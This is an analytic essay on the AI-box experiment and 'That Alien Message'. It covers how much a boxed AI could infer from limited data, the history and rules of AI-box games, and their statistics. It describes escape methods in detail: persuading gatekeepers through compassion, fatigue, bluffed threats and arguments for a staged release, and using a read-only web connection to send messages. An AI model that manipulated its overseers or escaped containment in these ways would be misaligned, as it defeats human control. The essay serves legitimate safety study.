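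However, each tiny correlation conveys very little. If a bit of the footage agrees with some yes-or-no fact about the guards 51% of the time, it carries about 0.0003 bits of information about that fact. The observer needs around 3,500 such bits, all independent, to learn as much as it would from one direct answer. A video has millions of bits, but neighbouring pixels and successive frames mostly repeat each other. The aliens in the story give humanity much better material when they appear on camera and start teaching.

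Another objection is that a mind that only watches can't run experiments, such as dropping a heavier apple or moving the lamp to see what the shadow does. The usual reply is that astronomers can't intervene either, yet they have worked out what stars are made of and found planets around them from slight, regular dimming. But astronomers recognise the elements in starlight because chemists have heated the same elements in laboratories on Earth. The objection is much weaker once a boxed mind can send messages to a gatekeeper, because each message is a small experiment on the gatekeeper.

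Yudkowsky anticipates part of the objection that the humans can read the grids only because of what they already know. He argues that people who had never seen a solid object projected onto a flat surface would still have invented the mathematics of projection, and that people who had never seen anything accelerate would have invented calculus for some other purpose, such as optimisation. He may be right, but the mathematicians who invented these tools had bodies and eyes and lived among moving objects. In Solomonoff induction, a lifetime of experience counts as data, so the story doesn't show how much a mind could learn from the First Grid alone.

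Finally, the ideal is uncomputable, which Yudkowsky accepts. He uses it as an upper limit, and says he would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data efficiently. But knowing the upper limit doesn't help anyone estimate how far below it a real mind would be.

Speed alone doesn't explain how a mind could learn so much from so little data. The humans in the story think about sixty billion (roughly 2³⁶) times faster than the aliens. If they searched for the right theory by trying every program in order of length, they would reach programs only 36 bits longer than the aliens could in the same time. Thirty-six bits is less than five characters of text. To get further, a fast mind needs insight that lets it skip most of the search.

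### People decode a made-up message

In June 2022, a member of the forum LessWrong posted a binary file as a contest to test how much people could work out from it. Members had been arguing about whether people could infer the physics of another universe from a few frames of video. In the contest's scenario, a friend at NASA has emailed the file and asked what to make of it. Contestants had two weeks to describe the process that generated the file, ideally as a short program, and could work together.

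The file held 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each, about 3% as much data as the story's First Grid. The generating program starts with a list of three numbers, 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and works through it in order, adding new numbers to the end as it goes. If the next two numbers both have absolute values below 2, it takes both and adds their product plus 1, then their difference and its negative. Otherwise it takes only the next number and adds half of it to the list.

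It first halves 1.3 and writes 0.65, because 2.1 is too large for the other rule. Then it halves 2.1 and writes 1.05. The next two numbers, −0.5 and 0.65, are both small enough for the other rule, so it writes 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

Contestants compressed the file, turned it into images and counted how many bits differed between its parts. One noticed that the file made sense as floating-point numbers, the standard way computers store decimals. After that the patterns were easier to see. Many numbers came right after their own negatives, and some were exactly half of an earlier number. Within two days a contestant posted a program that reproduced the file exactly.

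The designer, who had meant the puzzle to be fairly tricky, counted this as evidence for the power of intelligence, and it does show that people can quickly reconstruct an unfamiliar rule from a little data. But the contest was much easier than the problem in the story. The contestants shared a number format with the sender and knew that a short program existed. The designer also conceded that the file contained everything the program had produced, whereas a camera records only a small part of the world.

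A follow-up puzzle, *Challenge*, was much harder. The new program was about as short as the old one and used only whole numbers, but it took nearly ten minutes to run. *Challenge* said it would be a shock if anyone solved it, and that part of the point was to show how hard it is for humans to infer even fairly simple programs. A short rule can still be very hard to find, and Solomonoff induction ignores that difficulty because it counts only length.

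A message with a more realistic delivery took much longer to read. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* explained that an artist, a programmer and a scientist composed a simulated alien message for a project called A Sign in Space. In May 2023 a European spacecraft at Mars beamed it to Earth. According to a European Space Agency report that Slashdot quoted, 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio signal in ten days. Working out what it meant took a year, until a father and daughter recognised five amino acids in its clusters of white dots. Because the senders were human, the message reflected human ideas about what an alien might want to say.

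### Machines that watch planets

An experiment on orbits comes closer to Yudkowsky's claim, since it tests whether a machine trained on the movement of objects will discover the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of their planets. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for systems it had not been trained on.

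The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law. They trained it a little further on a small sample of the true gravitational forces and had it predict the rest. A network that relied on Newton's law internally should have predicted them well, but its predictions were poor. For each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers also used software to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. The software returned five different laws, all of them wrong. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method that was given the true positions, velocities and masses, the software found the correct law every time.

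In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's track and ten of its 450 force values, without telling them that the values were forces. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, but most of their guesses for the remaining values were poor as well. The models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the result is weak evidence of what an AI could do with the same task now.

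Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure on orbits depended on the network's design. The original design sorted positions into 7,000 bins per axis, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. They gave it continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make it more robust. When this network received the last 100 positions as input, it learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When it received only the last two, its internal activity matched the gravitational force almost perfectly.

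The same orbits thus led to Kepler's description in one network and to Newton's in the other because of an assumption built in beforehand. In the apple example too, the prior decides between theories that fit the data equally well. For the orbits, the researchers supplied the prior, and they chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need no more. Ellipses even gave better long-range predictions, so training for prediction alone would not have favored moving on to forces. The network also never produced an explicit law, so Liu and colleagues had to know what a force was to look for one inside it.

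In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity. This would be far easier than inferring the theory from a falling apple, because the model would have read all the physics that Einstein had. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, described early attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900, then told it about experiments that had led to quantum theory and about Einstein's thought experiment with the lift. It once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but mostly it imitated the style of old physics without making progress.

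Such models are still too weak for their failures to be much evidence. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that even the largest recall only a modest fraction of the events from before their cutoff dates, and that one of the best models does about as well on a reasoning test as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Successes would be hard to interpret too, because misdated texts can leak later knowledge into the training data. 张 mentions a 1930 model that could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

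A modern language model presents the opposite problem, because it has already read the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a mid-sized open model on pairs of rival explanations, some from the history of science and some invented. The model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein did with Lorentz's equations. It was right 87% of the time when it could see the names. With the names disguised, it did no better than chance, except on relativity, where it still got every answer right because the formula is recognisable by its algebra alone. If a present-day AI looked at an apple and proposed general relativity, nobody could tell whether it had inferred the theory or remembered it.

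### Why old ciphers are easier than the stars

In autumn 2026 AI models did very well at reading messages that had defeated people for centuries, a task that seems closer to the one in the story. The news agency AFP described the results in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an engineer with very little knowledge of codebreaking, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, written in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The model took six hours to do work that could have taken weeks by hand. Church thought AI mostly contributed "persistence". Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

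These are real results on problems that nobody designed as tests. But a codebreaker who knows the language starts with an enormous advantage, which we can calculate from the information limit. The simplest kind of cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to do this, so identifying the right one takes 88 bits. A letter could carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1.5. The codebreaker can use the remaining 3.2 bits per letter to rule out wrong keys, which produce gibberish. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28, so a message of 28 letters is enough in principle. The cipher on the 1809 letter was more complicated, but the same reasoning applies, and a codebreaker could also guess that a wartime letter to a general would be about troops.

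The humans in the story have no such language to check against, so they can't confirm a reading of the First Grid by seeing that it makes sense. For the physics, simplicity partly takes the place of a known language. An elegant law that predicts the next grid is probably right, just as a key that turns symbols into good French probably is. No comparable test exists for what the aliens want or what would persuade them, at least until they begin to explain themselves.

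A boxed language model is closer to Church's position than to that of the story's physicists, because it has read enormous amounts of text in the languages its guards write in. But having plenty of text in general doesn't guarantee having enough about one particular writer. Tomokiyo expects some of the ciphers on the list to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data to help an AI solve them.

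## Yudkowsky's own AI-box games, 2002 to about 2005

However much a boxed AI learns about its guards, it still has to persuade one of them to release it. Yudkowsky tried to test this step by playing the AI himself in five games between 2002 and about 2005. Three of the five gatekeepers let him out, and all the conversations remain secret.

### The five games

Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in the first game, in March 2002. He and Yudkowsky agreed only that they would talk for at least two hours and keep the conversation private. Yudkowsky would pay Russell $10 if the AI was still in the box at the end, but Russell released it.

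David McFadzean, the gatekeeper in the second game, was better known on the mailing lists than Russell. He remembered that Russell had let the AI out, but told Yudkowsky that this wasn't proof. Yudkowsky asked whether he believed that even a transhuman AI would fail to persuade him. McFadzean thought about it and answered that he couldn't imagine anything such an AI could say to persuade him. They played in early July with a $20 handicap, and McFadzean also let the AI out.

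When another subscriber marvelled that two hours of talk could change a committed person's mind, Yudkowsky pointed out that the McFadzean game had taken about four hours. McFadzean had to listen for only two, after which he could have left with his $20 and the AI still in the box. He chose to spend another two hours listening to someone who could win only if he gave in. A firm time limit might well have changed the result.

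Yudkowsky described three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible*, an October 2008 blog post about working on problems that look hopeless. People had started to offer him thousands of dollars, for example $5,000, if he could convince them to let him out. He was tempted by the money and played three of the challengers after checking that they could afford to lose it. He won the first game, lost the next two and stopped. He wrote that he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

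The gatekeepers in these games were reportedly Carl Shulman, who released the AI, and then Russell Wallace and D. Alex, who did not. Shulman later confirmed that he had released it. The dates are less certain. *AI-Box Experiment*, an anonymous web page, dates the offers of money to 2004 or 2005, but the page is not carefully written, since it describes the two-hour minimum as a maximum. Yudkowsky's writings place the three games only between July 2002 and October 2008.

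| Gatekeeper | Date | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell | March 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he stays in | Released |
| David McFadzean | July 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he stays in | Released |
| Carl Shulman | perhaps 2004–2005 | thousands of dollars | Released |
| Russell Wallace | perhaps 2004–2005 | thousands of dollars | Not released |
| D. Alex | perhaps 2004–2005 | thousands of dollars | Not released |

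Russell and McFadzean passed up a few dollars of Yudkowsky's money by releasing the AI. In the later games, on the terms he described in 2008, gatekeepers who released it had to pay thousands of dollars of their own.

### The rules and the reasons for them

Yudkowsky wrote out a full set of rules only after the McFadzean game. He says on the rules page that he had voluntarily followed the rules for the AI player in both games, and wished he had thought of the rules for the gatekeeper earlier. Russell and McFadzean had therefore been free to use some defences that the rules later prohibited.

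The AI player may promise anything inside the game, even "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain", but may not offer or threaten anything outside it, such as paying the gatekeeper $100 afterwards or sending a gang of thugs. A release won by a real bribe or threat would show only that money or fear can sway the person playing the gatekeeper, which nobody had disputed.

The release has to be voluntary, so an AI player who tricks the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" as the answer to some other question has not won. Getting limited internet access doesn't count as a win either. Yudkowsky's example is a connection that only lets the AI request web pages. Even on this seemingly read-only connection, the AI could send a message to whoever runs the server with every request, because it can include text of its choosing in the address.

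To win the game, the AI player has to get someone who knows what release means to agree to it. Network access is the decisive step in "That Alien Message", but a guard who grants it thinking it is harmless has only made a technical mistake, which would not meet this condition. Yudkowsky made the condition this strict to match the "very strong claim" he was defending, that a superintelligence can take over a human mind.

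The gatekeeper's main duty is to keep talking for the agreed minimum time. The gatekeeper may not turn away from the screen to listen to classical music, or announce that the AI's hardware will be destroyed as soon as it argues for its freedom. Yudkowsky wanted to test people who had said that no words could persuade them, so they had to read what the AI wrote. Otherwise the gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.

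Some of the rules deal with things that two people in a chat can't simulate. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both players treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can skip ahead a week. The AI player also decides the result of every test, so the gatekeeper can't report that the cure killed all the patients. The AI player even decides what an inspection of the AI's source code finds, because Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI this advanced could rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts.

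This helps the AI player a good deal, because a real AI would have to produce the cure, and a real laboratory could test it before deciding anything. But the gatekeeper doesn't have to be impressed. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gatekeeper who replies, legitimately, that they don't care how the AI was built and aren't letting it out.

The gatekeeper has the right to release the AI and decides alone. Persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone therefore doesn't count, though Yudkowsky thought a real AI might escape that way if security were lax. The gatekeeper may ask the AI to respond to advice from imaginary friends but may not consult real ones. Yudkowsky's opponents had claimed that they themselves would not give in, and a committee would not have tested that claim.

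These restrictions may make the gatekeeper's job harder than a real guard's. The builders of a real box could let the guard sleep on a decision, talk to colleagues and check the AI's claims. In other ways the gatekeeper's job is easier, because the game lasts only a couple of hours and the opponent is human.

Anders Sandberg, another subscriber, thought of trying the scenario with his role-playing group, but worried it might be too easy because the group had just accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation. Yudkowsky asked him to label any result as role-playing. He explained that both sides in a role-playing game should have a fair chance of winning, but the experiment didn't need to be balanced, because finding that the AI player had no chance would have been a fair answer to the question.

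Michael Wiik objected that an AI player could lie, and that the first lie might be the promise to follow the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has the final say on what the rules allow and must send the message announcing the release. The AI player therefore can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and "If you can get consent, that shows something in itself." This protects the gatekeeper well enough, but people reading the announcement still can't tell whether the two players cheated together.

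### The secrecy rule

Neither player may reveal anything about a game except its outcome, unless both agree. One purpose of the rule is to spare the players embarrassment, so that the AI player can use trickery and the gatekeeper can be as stubborn as they like. Yudkowsky gave the other purpose when he refused a subscriber's request to see the first two conversations. He expected readers to say that they wouldn't have been convinced. He thought that if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them.

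He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives complete control of a computer. The remark was presumably a joke, and it doesn't fit the later games, since such a password would also have worked on the last two gatekeepers. A commenter on *Shut up and do the impossible* pointed out that anyone with that power would never have to worry about finding donors for the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that he had used no especially clever trick and had won "the hard way".

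Yudkowsky's worry about readers is reasonable. An AI player chooses arguments to suit one gatekeeper, who after hours of conversation is in a different state from someone skimming the transcript. Even if those arguments would fail on a reader who finds them weak, other arguments might work.

But secrecy also prevents people from checking the result. Responding to Yudkowsky's 2008 account, Ron Garret complained that "keeping experimental data secret is anathema to science". He said the players could easily have faked a win if the AI player sent the gatekeeper $500 during the game and promised another $500 for announcing a release. Garret thought this was by far the most probable explanation from a Bayesian point of view.

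Whether he was right depends on what one believed beforehand. Imagine a sceptic who gives a 1% chance that the players arranged the first two wins, a 1% chance that a skilled persuader can win half of such games, and a 98% chance that even a skilled persuader wins only one in a hundred. If the wins were arranged, two in a row are certain. If the persuader wins half the time, their probability is 1/4, and if the persuader almost never wins it is 1/10,000. After hearing of both wins, the sceptic should put the chances at about

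- 79% that the players arranged the wins,
- 20% that the persuader wins half the time,
- 1% that the persuader almost never wins.

So the sceptic has to give up the original view, but mostly in favour of the view that the games were faked. Someone who started with a 20% chance of skilled persuasion, and the same 1% chance of a fake, would end up about 83% confident that it was skilled persuasion. Because the transcripts are hidden, the games are therefore least convincing to sceptics, the people Yudkowsky most wanted to reach.

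There is some evidence that Yudkowsky didn't fake his wins. Garret quoted a gatekeeper, apparently Russell Wallace, who said that he and Yudkowsky had used no cheap tricks and had followed both the letter and the spirit of the rules. But Wallace reportedly kept the AI in the box, so he was describing a game that Yudkowsky lost. Yudkowsky's losses are stronger evidence. If he had faked his wins, he would have had little reason to play against people with thousands of dollars at stake, and even less reason to tell everyone when he lost. The losses don't settle the matter, because the offers he described put the gatekeepers' money at risk and not his, but a bribe still seems unlikely.

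Readers of *Shut up and do the impossible* suggested a subtler possibility, without any payment. The AI player tells the gatekeeper that if the public hears of a failed escape, people will think boxing is safe, and that this could help to destroy humanity. The AI player argues that ten dollars is nothing in comparison, so the gatekeeper should announce a release and never explain why. One commenter admitted that this arguably breaks the rule against real-world stakes, but thought the AI player could defend it as merely pointing out stakes that already existed.

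The rule is broader than that defence allows, because it bans "any real-world considerations", not just payments. Yudkowsky says he kept to it, but he hadn't written it down when he played Russell and McFadzean, and without transcripts readers have to take his word. If he did win this way, the result would be weak evidence about a real AI, whose gatekeeper would have no reason to care about the publicity. He would still have had to convince people who believed in boxing that it doesn't work, which would be a different kind of achievement.

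Garret later signed up to play the AI in a game of his own. While preparing, he found an approach he thought might work, but only if the gatekeeper had never heard of it. He wrote that if he explained it, anyone could truthfully answer that it would never work. He lost, but this might be another reason for an honest AI player to keep a method secret.

### Finney's proposal

Hal Finney, the subscriber who had marvelled at the two hours, was impressed by the first two games. But he asked why Russell and McFadzean, who had said they were firmly committed to keeping the AI in, wanted to do so, and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. A gatekeeper with no particular reason to refuse is easy to persuade, however firmly they say they will refuse.

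Finney proposed a public conversation with the gatekeeper before each game. Other people would ask the gatekeeper such questions and suggest further reasons for keeping the AI in the box, and anyone could read the transcript afterwards. If the gatekeeper released the AI, readers would know what sort of commitment the gatekeeper had abandoned. Within hours, Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point", promised to suggest it the next time he set up a game, and added it to his page of rules. He did not mention any such conversation in his 2008 account of the later games.

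The idea is good because it gets around most of Yudkowsky's reasons for secrecy. Readers would learn how determined the gatekeeper had been without learning which arguments worked. It would probably also have made the AI player's job harder, since people find it more embarrassing to abandon a position they have just defended in public.

Finney's proposal would not have revealed a bribe or an appeal to the good of the cause. To detect either, a trusted person would have had to read the conversation and report only whether the players had kept to the rules. Yudkowsky had already suggested an observer for a variant in which the AI can also win by tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a dangerous gift. This third person listens to the chat and judges whether the trick has worked. Such an observer could have checked the ordinary games too.

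### Conviction, curiosity and money

In 2002, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to contain a transhuman AI in a box and said they couldn't imagine how the AI could persuade them. He broke this policy for the later games. By his account, the people who offered him thousands of dollars did not sincerely believe that even a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them, and "they were just curious".

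A gatekeeper's curiosity can help the AI player. Shulman said he went into his game intending not to care about the money and wanting to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win, whether money or reputation, and thought that his own game had made Yudkowsky overconfident. Yudkowsky has also said that higher-stakes games are hard.

Five games are too few to show that Yudkowsky's methods stop working once the gatekeeper has something to lose. If the stakes made no difference and he won three of the five games, the chance that both low-stakes games would be among his wins is 3 in 10. If Shulman's game is grouped with those two because he was indifferent to the money, then all three gatekeepers who cared little about the money released the AI and the other two did not. The chance of that split happening by accident is 1 in 10, but the grouping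 relies on an explanation Shulman gave after the results were known.

People also disagree about which stakes are more realistic. A gatekeeper who might lose $5,000 has a reason to say no even if the AI's arguments are excellent, because saying yes means losing real money to save an imaginary world. Small stakes avoid this problem if the gatekeeper takes the role seriously, but they also leave the gatekeeper with nothing to fear. Neither kind of game reproduces the position of a real AI's guard, who would have much more to fear than losing $5,000 and also much more to hope for, since a safe AI might cure diseases.

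### Three wins in five

Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence. If the reports are honest, two gatekeepers, Russell and McFadzean, released the AI, and one release is enough to discredit a gatekeeper's certainty of refusing.

The games are much less useful for estimating how often such an attempt succeeds. Suppose that Yudkowsky had the same chance *p* of winning every game. The exact 95% interval leaves out values of *p* that would make three wins in five too surprising. At its lower end, he would win three or more games only 2.5% of the time:

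10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.147.

At its upper end, he would win three or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

1 − 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) − *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.947.

The interval therefore runs from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky might have usually failed but been lucky in his early games, or almost always succeeded but been unlucky in the games he lost. With 60 wins in 100 games, the interval would have been about 50% to 70%.

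Even this wide interval is valid only if the chance of winning was the same in every game and the games were independent. The chance can hardly have been constant, since the stakes changed, the gatekeepers changed from believers in boxing to curious challengers, and Yudkowsky gained experience. The games weren't independent either, since McFadzean knew that Russell had released the AI, and Yudkowsky played the last game after a loss that he took badly.

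He also stopped because he was losing, but this has only a small effect on the interval. If he had planned from the start to stop at his second loss, the lower end would rise to about 19% and the upper end would stay the same.

A more serious problem is that the gatekeepers were not a random sample. All five were willing to spend hours talking to Yudkowsky about releasing an AI, and he decided which challenges to accept. A laboratory could choose guards with the opposite qualities, such as a lack of curiosity. Yudkowsky also played the AI every time, so the interval can't separate his talent from the weakness of gatekeepers in general.

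Even the lower end of the interval would be too high for a security system. If a boxed AI had a 15% chance of release in each conversation and the conversations were independent, it would have an 80% chance of getting out within ten conversations. Real conversations wouldn't be independent, because a guard who has refused nine times may find it easier to refuse again, or may be getting tired.

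## AI-box games played by others

Other people have also played the AI, and their games can help show whether Yudkowsky's wins depended on his talent. A few have published what they said.

### Corwin's 26 games

Justin Corwin played the longest series of games very early on. He played the AI 26 times and talked his way out in many games but not all, according to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the forum where most of the later players met. AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists the same 26 trials. Corwin reported them to the SL4 list in July 2002, the month of the McFadzean game. He set no time limit, and he approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him.

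Neither page gives the number of releases. In 2013 a LessWrong reader, warning that their memory was "extremely fallible", recalled a series in which every gatekeeper let the AI out except one, a fundamentalist Christian who refused to discuss the matter past a certain point. Another reader thought this must be Corwin's series. If both were right, Corwin won 25 of 26 games. That would be remarkable, especially among people who had not volunteered, but it is too poorly documented to rely on.

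### The games from 2012 to 2024

Two pairs of LessWrong members played in 2012. Normal_Anomaly kept lessdazed in the box, but the ending depended on facts about the AI's origins that the players hadn't settled beforehand. They halved their wager of 50 karma, the forum's points, and Normal_Anomaly admitted that a real AI would have had a good chance of getting out.

Dorikka (2012) published the conversation from the other game in *AI Box Log*. MileyCyrus played an oracle, a boxed AI used only to answer questions, and offered next week's lottery numbers as a gift. Dorikka wouldn't use them. MileyCyrus objected that a guard who trusts none of an oracle's answers wins only a pyrrhic victory, because the oracle is then useless. Dorikka relented and took the money, but refused a cure for cancer because it was too complicated to check. A real laboratory could also accept only answers simple enough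 to verify.

The most active player after Corwin was a LessWrong member called Tuxedage, who lost as the AI in January 2013. He reported two wins that September in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one as the gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider and one as the AI against SoundLogic. So many people then wanted to play him that he accepted only the highest bidders. They paid $300 for a game, or $750 if he won.

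Tuxedage lost both games he played on these terms. Alexei held out for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, and an anonymous gatekeeper for five hours and 17,000 words. Tuxedage later announced a win against another anonymous gatekeeper and gave his record as three wins and three losses. If that record counts his win as gatekeeper, he won two of five games as the AI. Otherwise, it includes a win he gave no details of, and he won three of six.

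*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes the best-documented release. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, was a regular role-playing partner who put pinkgothic's chance of winning at 0%. They agreed that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18. Tarwedge was trying to run down the clock but forgot to check the time, and he released the AI about two minutes after the deadline, when he had already won. An outside reviewer still counted the game as a win for the AI. The logs are public, but the players reconstructed part of them from memory because Tarwedge's computer restarted during the game.

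In 2024 the software engineer Datawitch played the Gatekeeper against a housemate called Ra and lost after about four hours. Datawitch had at first brushed off the challenge because losing seemed impossible (Datawitch, 2024, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*). In another game, a player called Double threatened to send the Gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil, a stream of disgusting text until DaemonicSigil gave in. The threat was a bluff. DaemonicSigil replied "Acknowledged", and Double eventually forfeited.

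The table lists these games and two others. A dash stands for an unknown.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Stakes | Length | Release? | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 people | — | no limit | many, not all | — |
| 2012 | lessdazed | Normal_Anomaly | 25 karma | — | no | — |
| 2012 | MileyCyrus | Dorikka | — | 2 hours agreed | no | yes |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | a LessWrong member | — | — | no | no |
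| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | — | — | no | — |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | — | — | yes | no |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300, or $750 on release | 2 h 30 min | no | no |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | anonymous | $300, or $750 on release | 5 h | no | no |
| late 2013 | Tuxedage | anonymous | — | — | yes | no |
| 2014 | Khoth | — | — | — | no | yes |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | none | 2 h 32 min | yes | yes, partly from memory |
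| 2013 or later | a LessWrong member | anonymous | — | 2 h 20 min | no | no |
| 2013 or later | Double | DaemonicSigil | none | — | no | extracts |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | none | about 4 h | yes | no |

In the 13 games outside Corwin's series, the gatekeeper released the AI four times. People other than Yudkowsky can therefore win as the AI, though most who have tried have lost.

In an October 2025 game with the roles reversed, a human played the superintelligence and Anthropic's model Claude played a researcher interviewing it. Claude was forewarned, because its instructions described the session as a recreation of the AI-box experiment.

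### What it is like to play

Many players found the game much more unpleasant than might be expected of a typed conversation. Datawitch compared it to a "social marathon". pinkgothic was shaking at the end and then felt like a fraud for several days, convinced of having cheated without knowing how. Tuxedage wrote that some of the methods he invented disgusted him because they were so manipulative, though all were within the rules, and that losing to Alexei upset him for days. The gatekeeper who beat him in January 2013 also found that game emotionally wrecking. Other games were dull, and one gatekeeper who won thought the game too uninteresting to write about.

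Hardly any of the gatekeepers who released the AI had expected to. They mention appeals to compassion or conscience, personal pressure and fatigue more often than an argument they couldn't answer. Tarwedge seems to have run out of reasons to refuse, or lost track of them.

When asked whether he still stood by the release, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought he did not, and that he had gone through a temporary phase of wanting to let the AI out. A temporary phase is enough for the AI to escape if the guard can open the box immediately. If the guard's decision took effect only after a night's sleep, an AI that won this way might stay in the box.

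Gatekeepers who won were also impressed. Alexei had given Tuxedage a 2% chance of beating him, and the anonymous gatekeeper had given him less than 1%. Afterwards they put his chance against an average person at 80% and 90%, respectively. Tuxedage himself had expected to win with 90% probability in one game (before a change in the rules) and 85% in the other. If those forecasts had been right, he would have had only a 1.5% chance of losing both games. He wondered whether the gatekeepers praised him because they had paid $300 for the experience.

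In every game of known length that the AI won, the gatekeeper let it out only after the agreed minimum time had passed. Tarwedge was two minutes over, while Datawitch and McFadzean each stayed about two extra hours. Alexei had to leave as soon as his time was up, and Tuxedage, who played the AI, thought he would have won if Alexei had stayed. Extra time doesn't always help the AI, since the anonymous gatekeeper won after five hours, but a guard whose shift ends at a fixed time would probably be safer than one who can stay on out of interest.

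### Who plays, and which games people hear about

Almost all of these players volunteered, and volunteers are probably more curious than most people and perhaps more willing to follow a strange argument to its conclusion. One LessWrong reader suspected that the forum's members release the AI because they take arguments too seriously, a fault the reader thought the general population mostly lacks. DaemonicSigil, however, guessed that Double's bluff would work on 15% of LessWrong members and 20% of people in general, and nobody has tested either opinion.

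Tuxedage's fees further limited who played against him. People who pay $300 for an optional game are likely to be very sure of winning or very keen to see how they might lose. They would also lose another $450 if they gave in. Tuxedage pointed out that, unlike Yudkowsky, he had played against people who already thought a superintelligence could beat them. Alexei put that chance at 99%. Tarwedge, who put it at 25%, was closer to the people Yudkowsky had wanted to convince, who believed boxing would work.

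The games people hear about aren't a fair sample of those played, because a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to report. After Datawitch's account appeared, one commenter said they had won as gatekeeper without reporting it and asked whether others had done the same. Another recalled beating a friend "with ease" around 2015. Michaelos, who cited Yudkowsky's rules when explaining his own informal games, found that no gatekeeper would let out even unpowered fragments of the AI.

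If players reported every release but only one refusal in three, the nine refusals in the table would represent 27, and the share of games that end in release would fall from 31% to 13%. Nobody knows the real reporting rate, but selective reporting almost certainly makes releases look more common than they are.

Some sceptics have offered to bet on the game. One of Datawitch's readers would stake $10,000 as gatekeeper against an AI player's $1,000. Such a bet is worth taking for anyone who has more than a one-in-eleven chance of winning and can afford the loss. A second reader offered to play gatekeeper at similar odds, while another declined because they expected to lose. This suggests that people who might play the AI don't think they have a good chance, but a $10,000 stake also makes the game much harder for the AI to win than most of those in the table.

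### How the rules affect the result

Tuxedage thought Yudkowsky's rules made it too easy for a gatekeeper to ignore the AI. As he read them, a gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without considering it, or browse Facebook during the game, so he banned both. This makes the conversation better but the test less realistic, because a real guard who felt in danger of giving in could stop reading. Double's threat had a chance of working only because the rules required DaemonicSigil to read whatever came next. The AI player, by contrast, doesn't have to keep the conversation going, and critics noted that an AI player could try to wear the gatekeeper down with long silences or abuse.

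Alexei asked to decide what was true in the imaginary world, which is normally up to the AI player. He worried about a backstory in which the AI's makers had taken extraordinary care to make it safe. Tuxedage agreed, so if the AI said that people were dying every day it stayed in the box, Alexei could answer that nobody dies in this world. He later said he would have lost under the usual rule.

Even a modest backstory can help the AI. pinkgothic and Tarwedge agreed that competent people had built the AI in their game. The reviewer worried that this backstory made Tarwedge more inclined to trust the AI, though probably not enough to change the result.

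The main differences from a real box push in both directions.

| In the game | Whom it helps |
|---|---|
| The gatekeeper has to read and reply for two hours or more | AI player |
| The gatekeeper decides alone and on the spot | AI player |
| The AI player usually decides the facts and the results of tests | AI player |
| Release does no real harm | AI player |
| Refusal gives up no real cure and hurts no real mind | gatekeeper |
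| The AI player is only human | gatekeeper |
| The conversation ends after a few hours, not years | gatekeeper |
| Only a knowing, voluntary release counts | gatekeeper |

One game shows how much the last rule can matter. The gatekeeper kept saying that a test was illegal or that a colleague had to approve something, and the AI player ran out of time after two hours and 20 minutes. By then the gatekeeper had granted the AI access to the databases of 500 hospitals and to live video from mobile phones, and had released its nanobots into the atmosphere. The AI player accepted defeat, but a real AI in that position would already have escaped.

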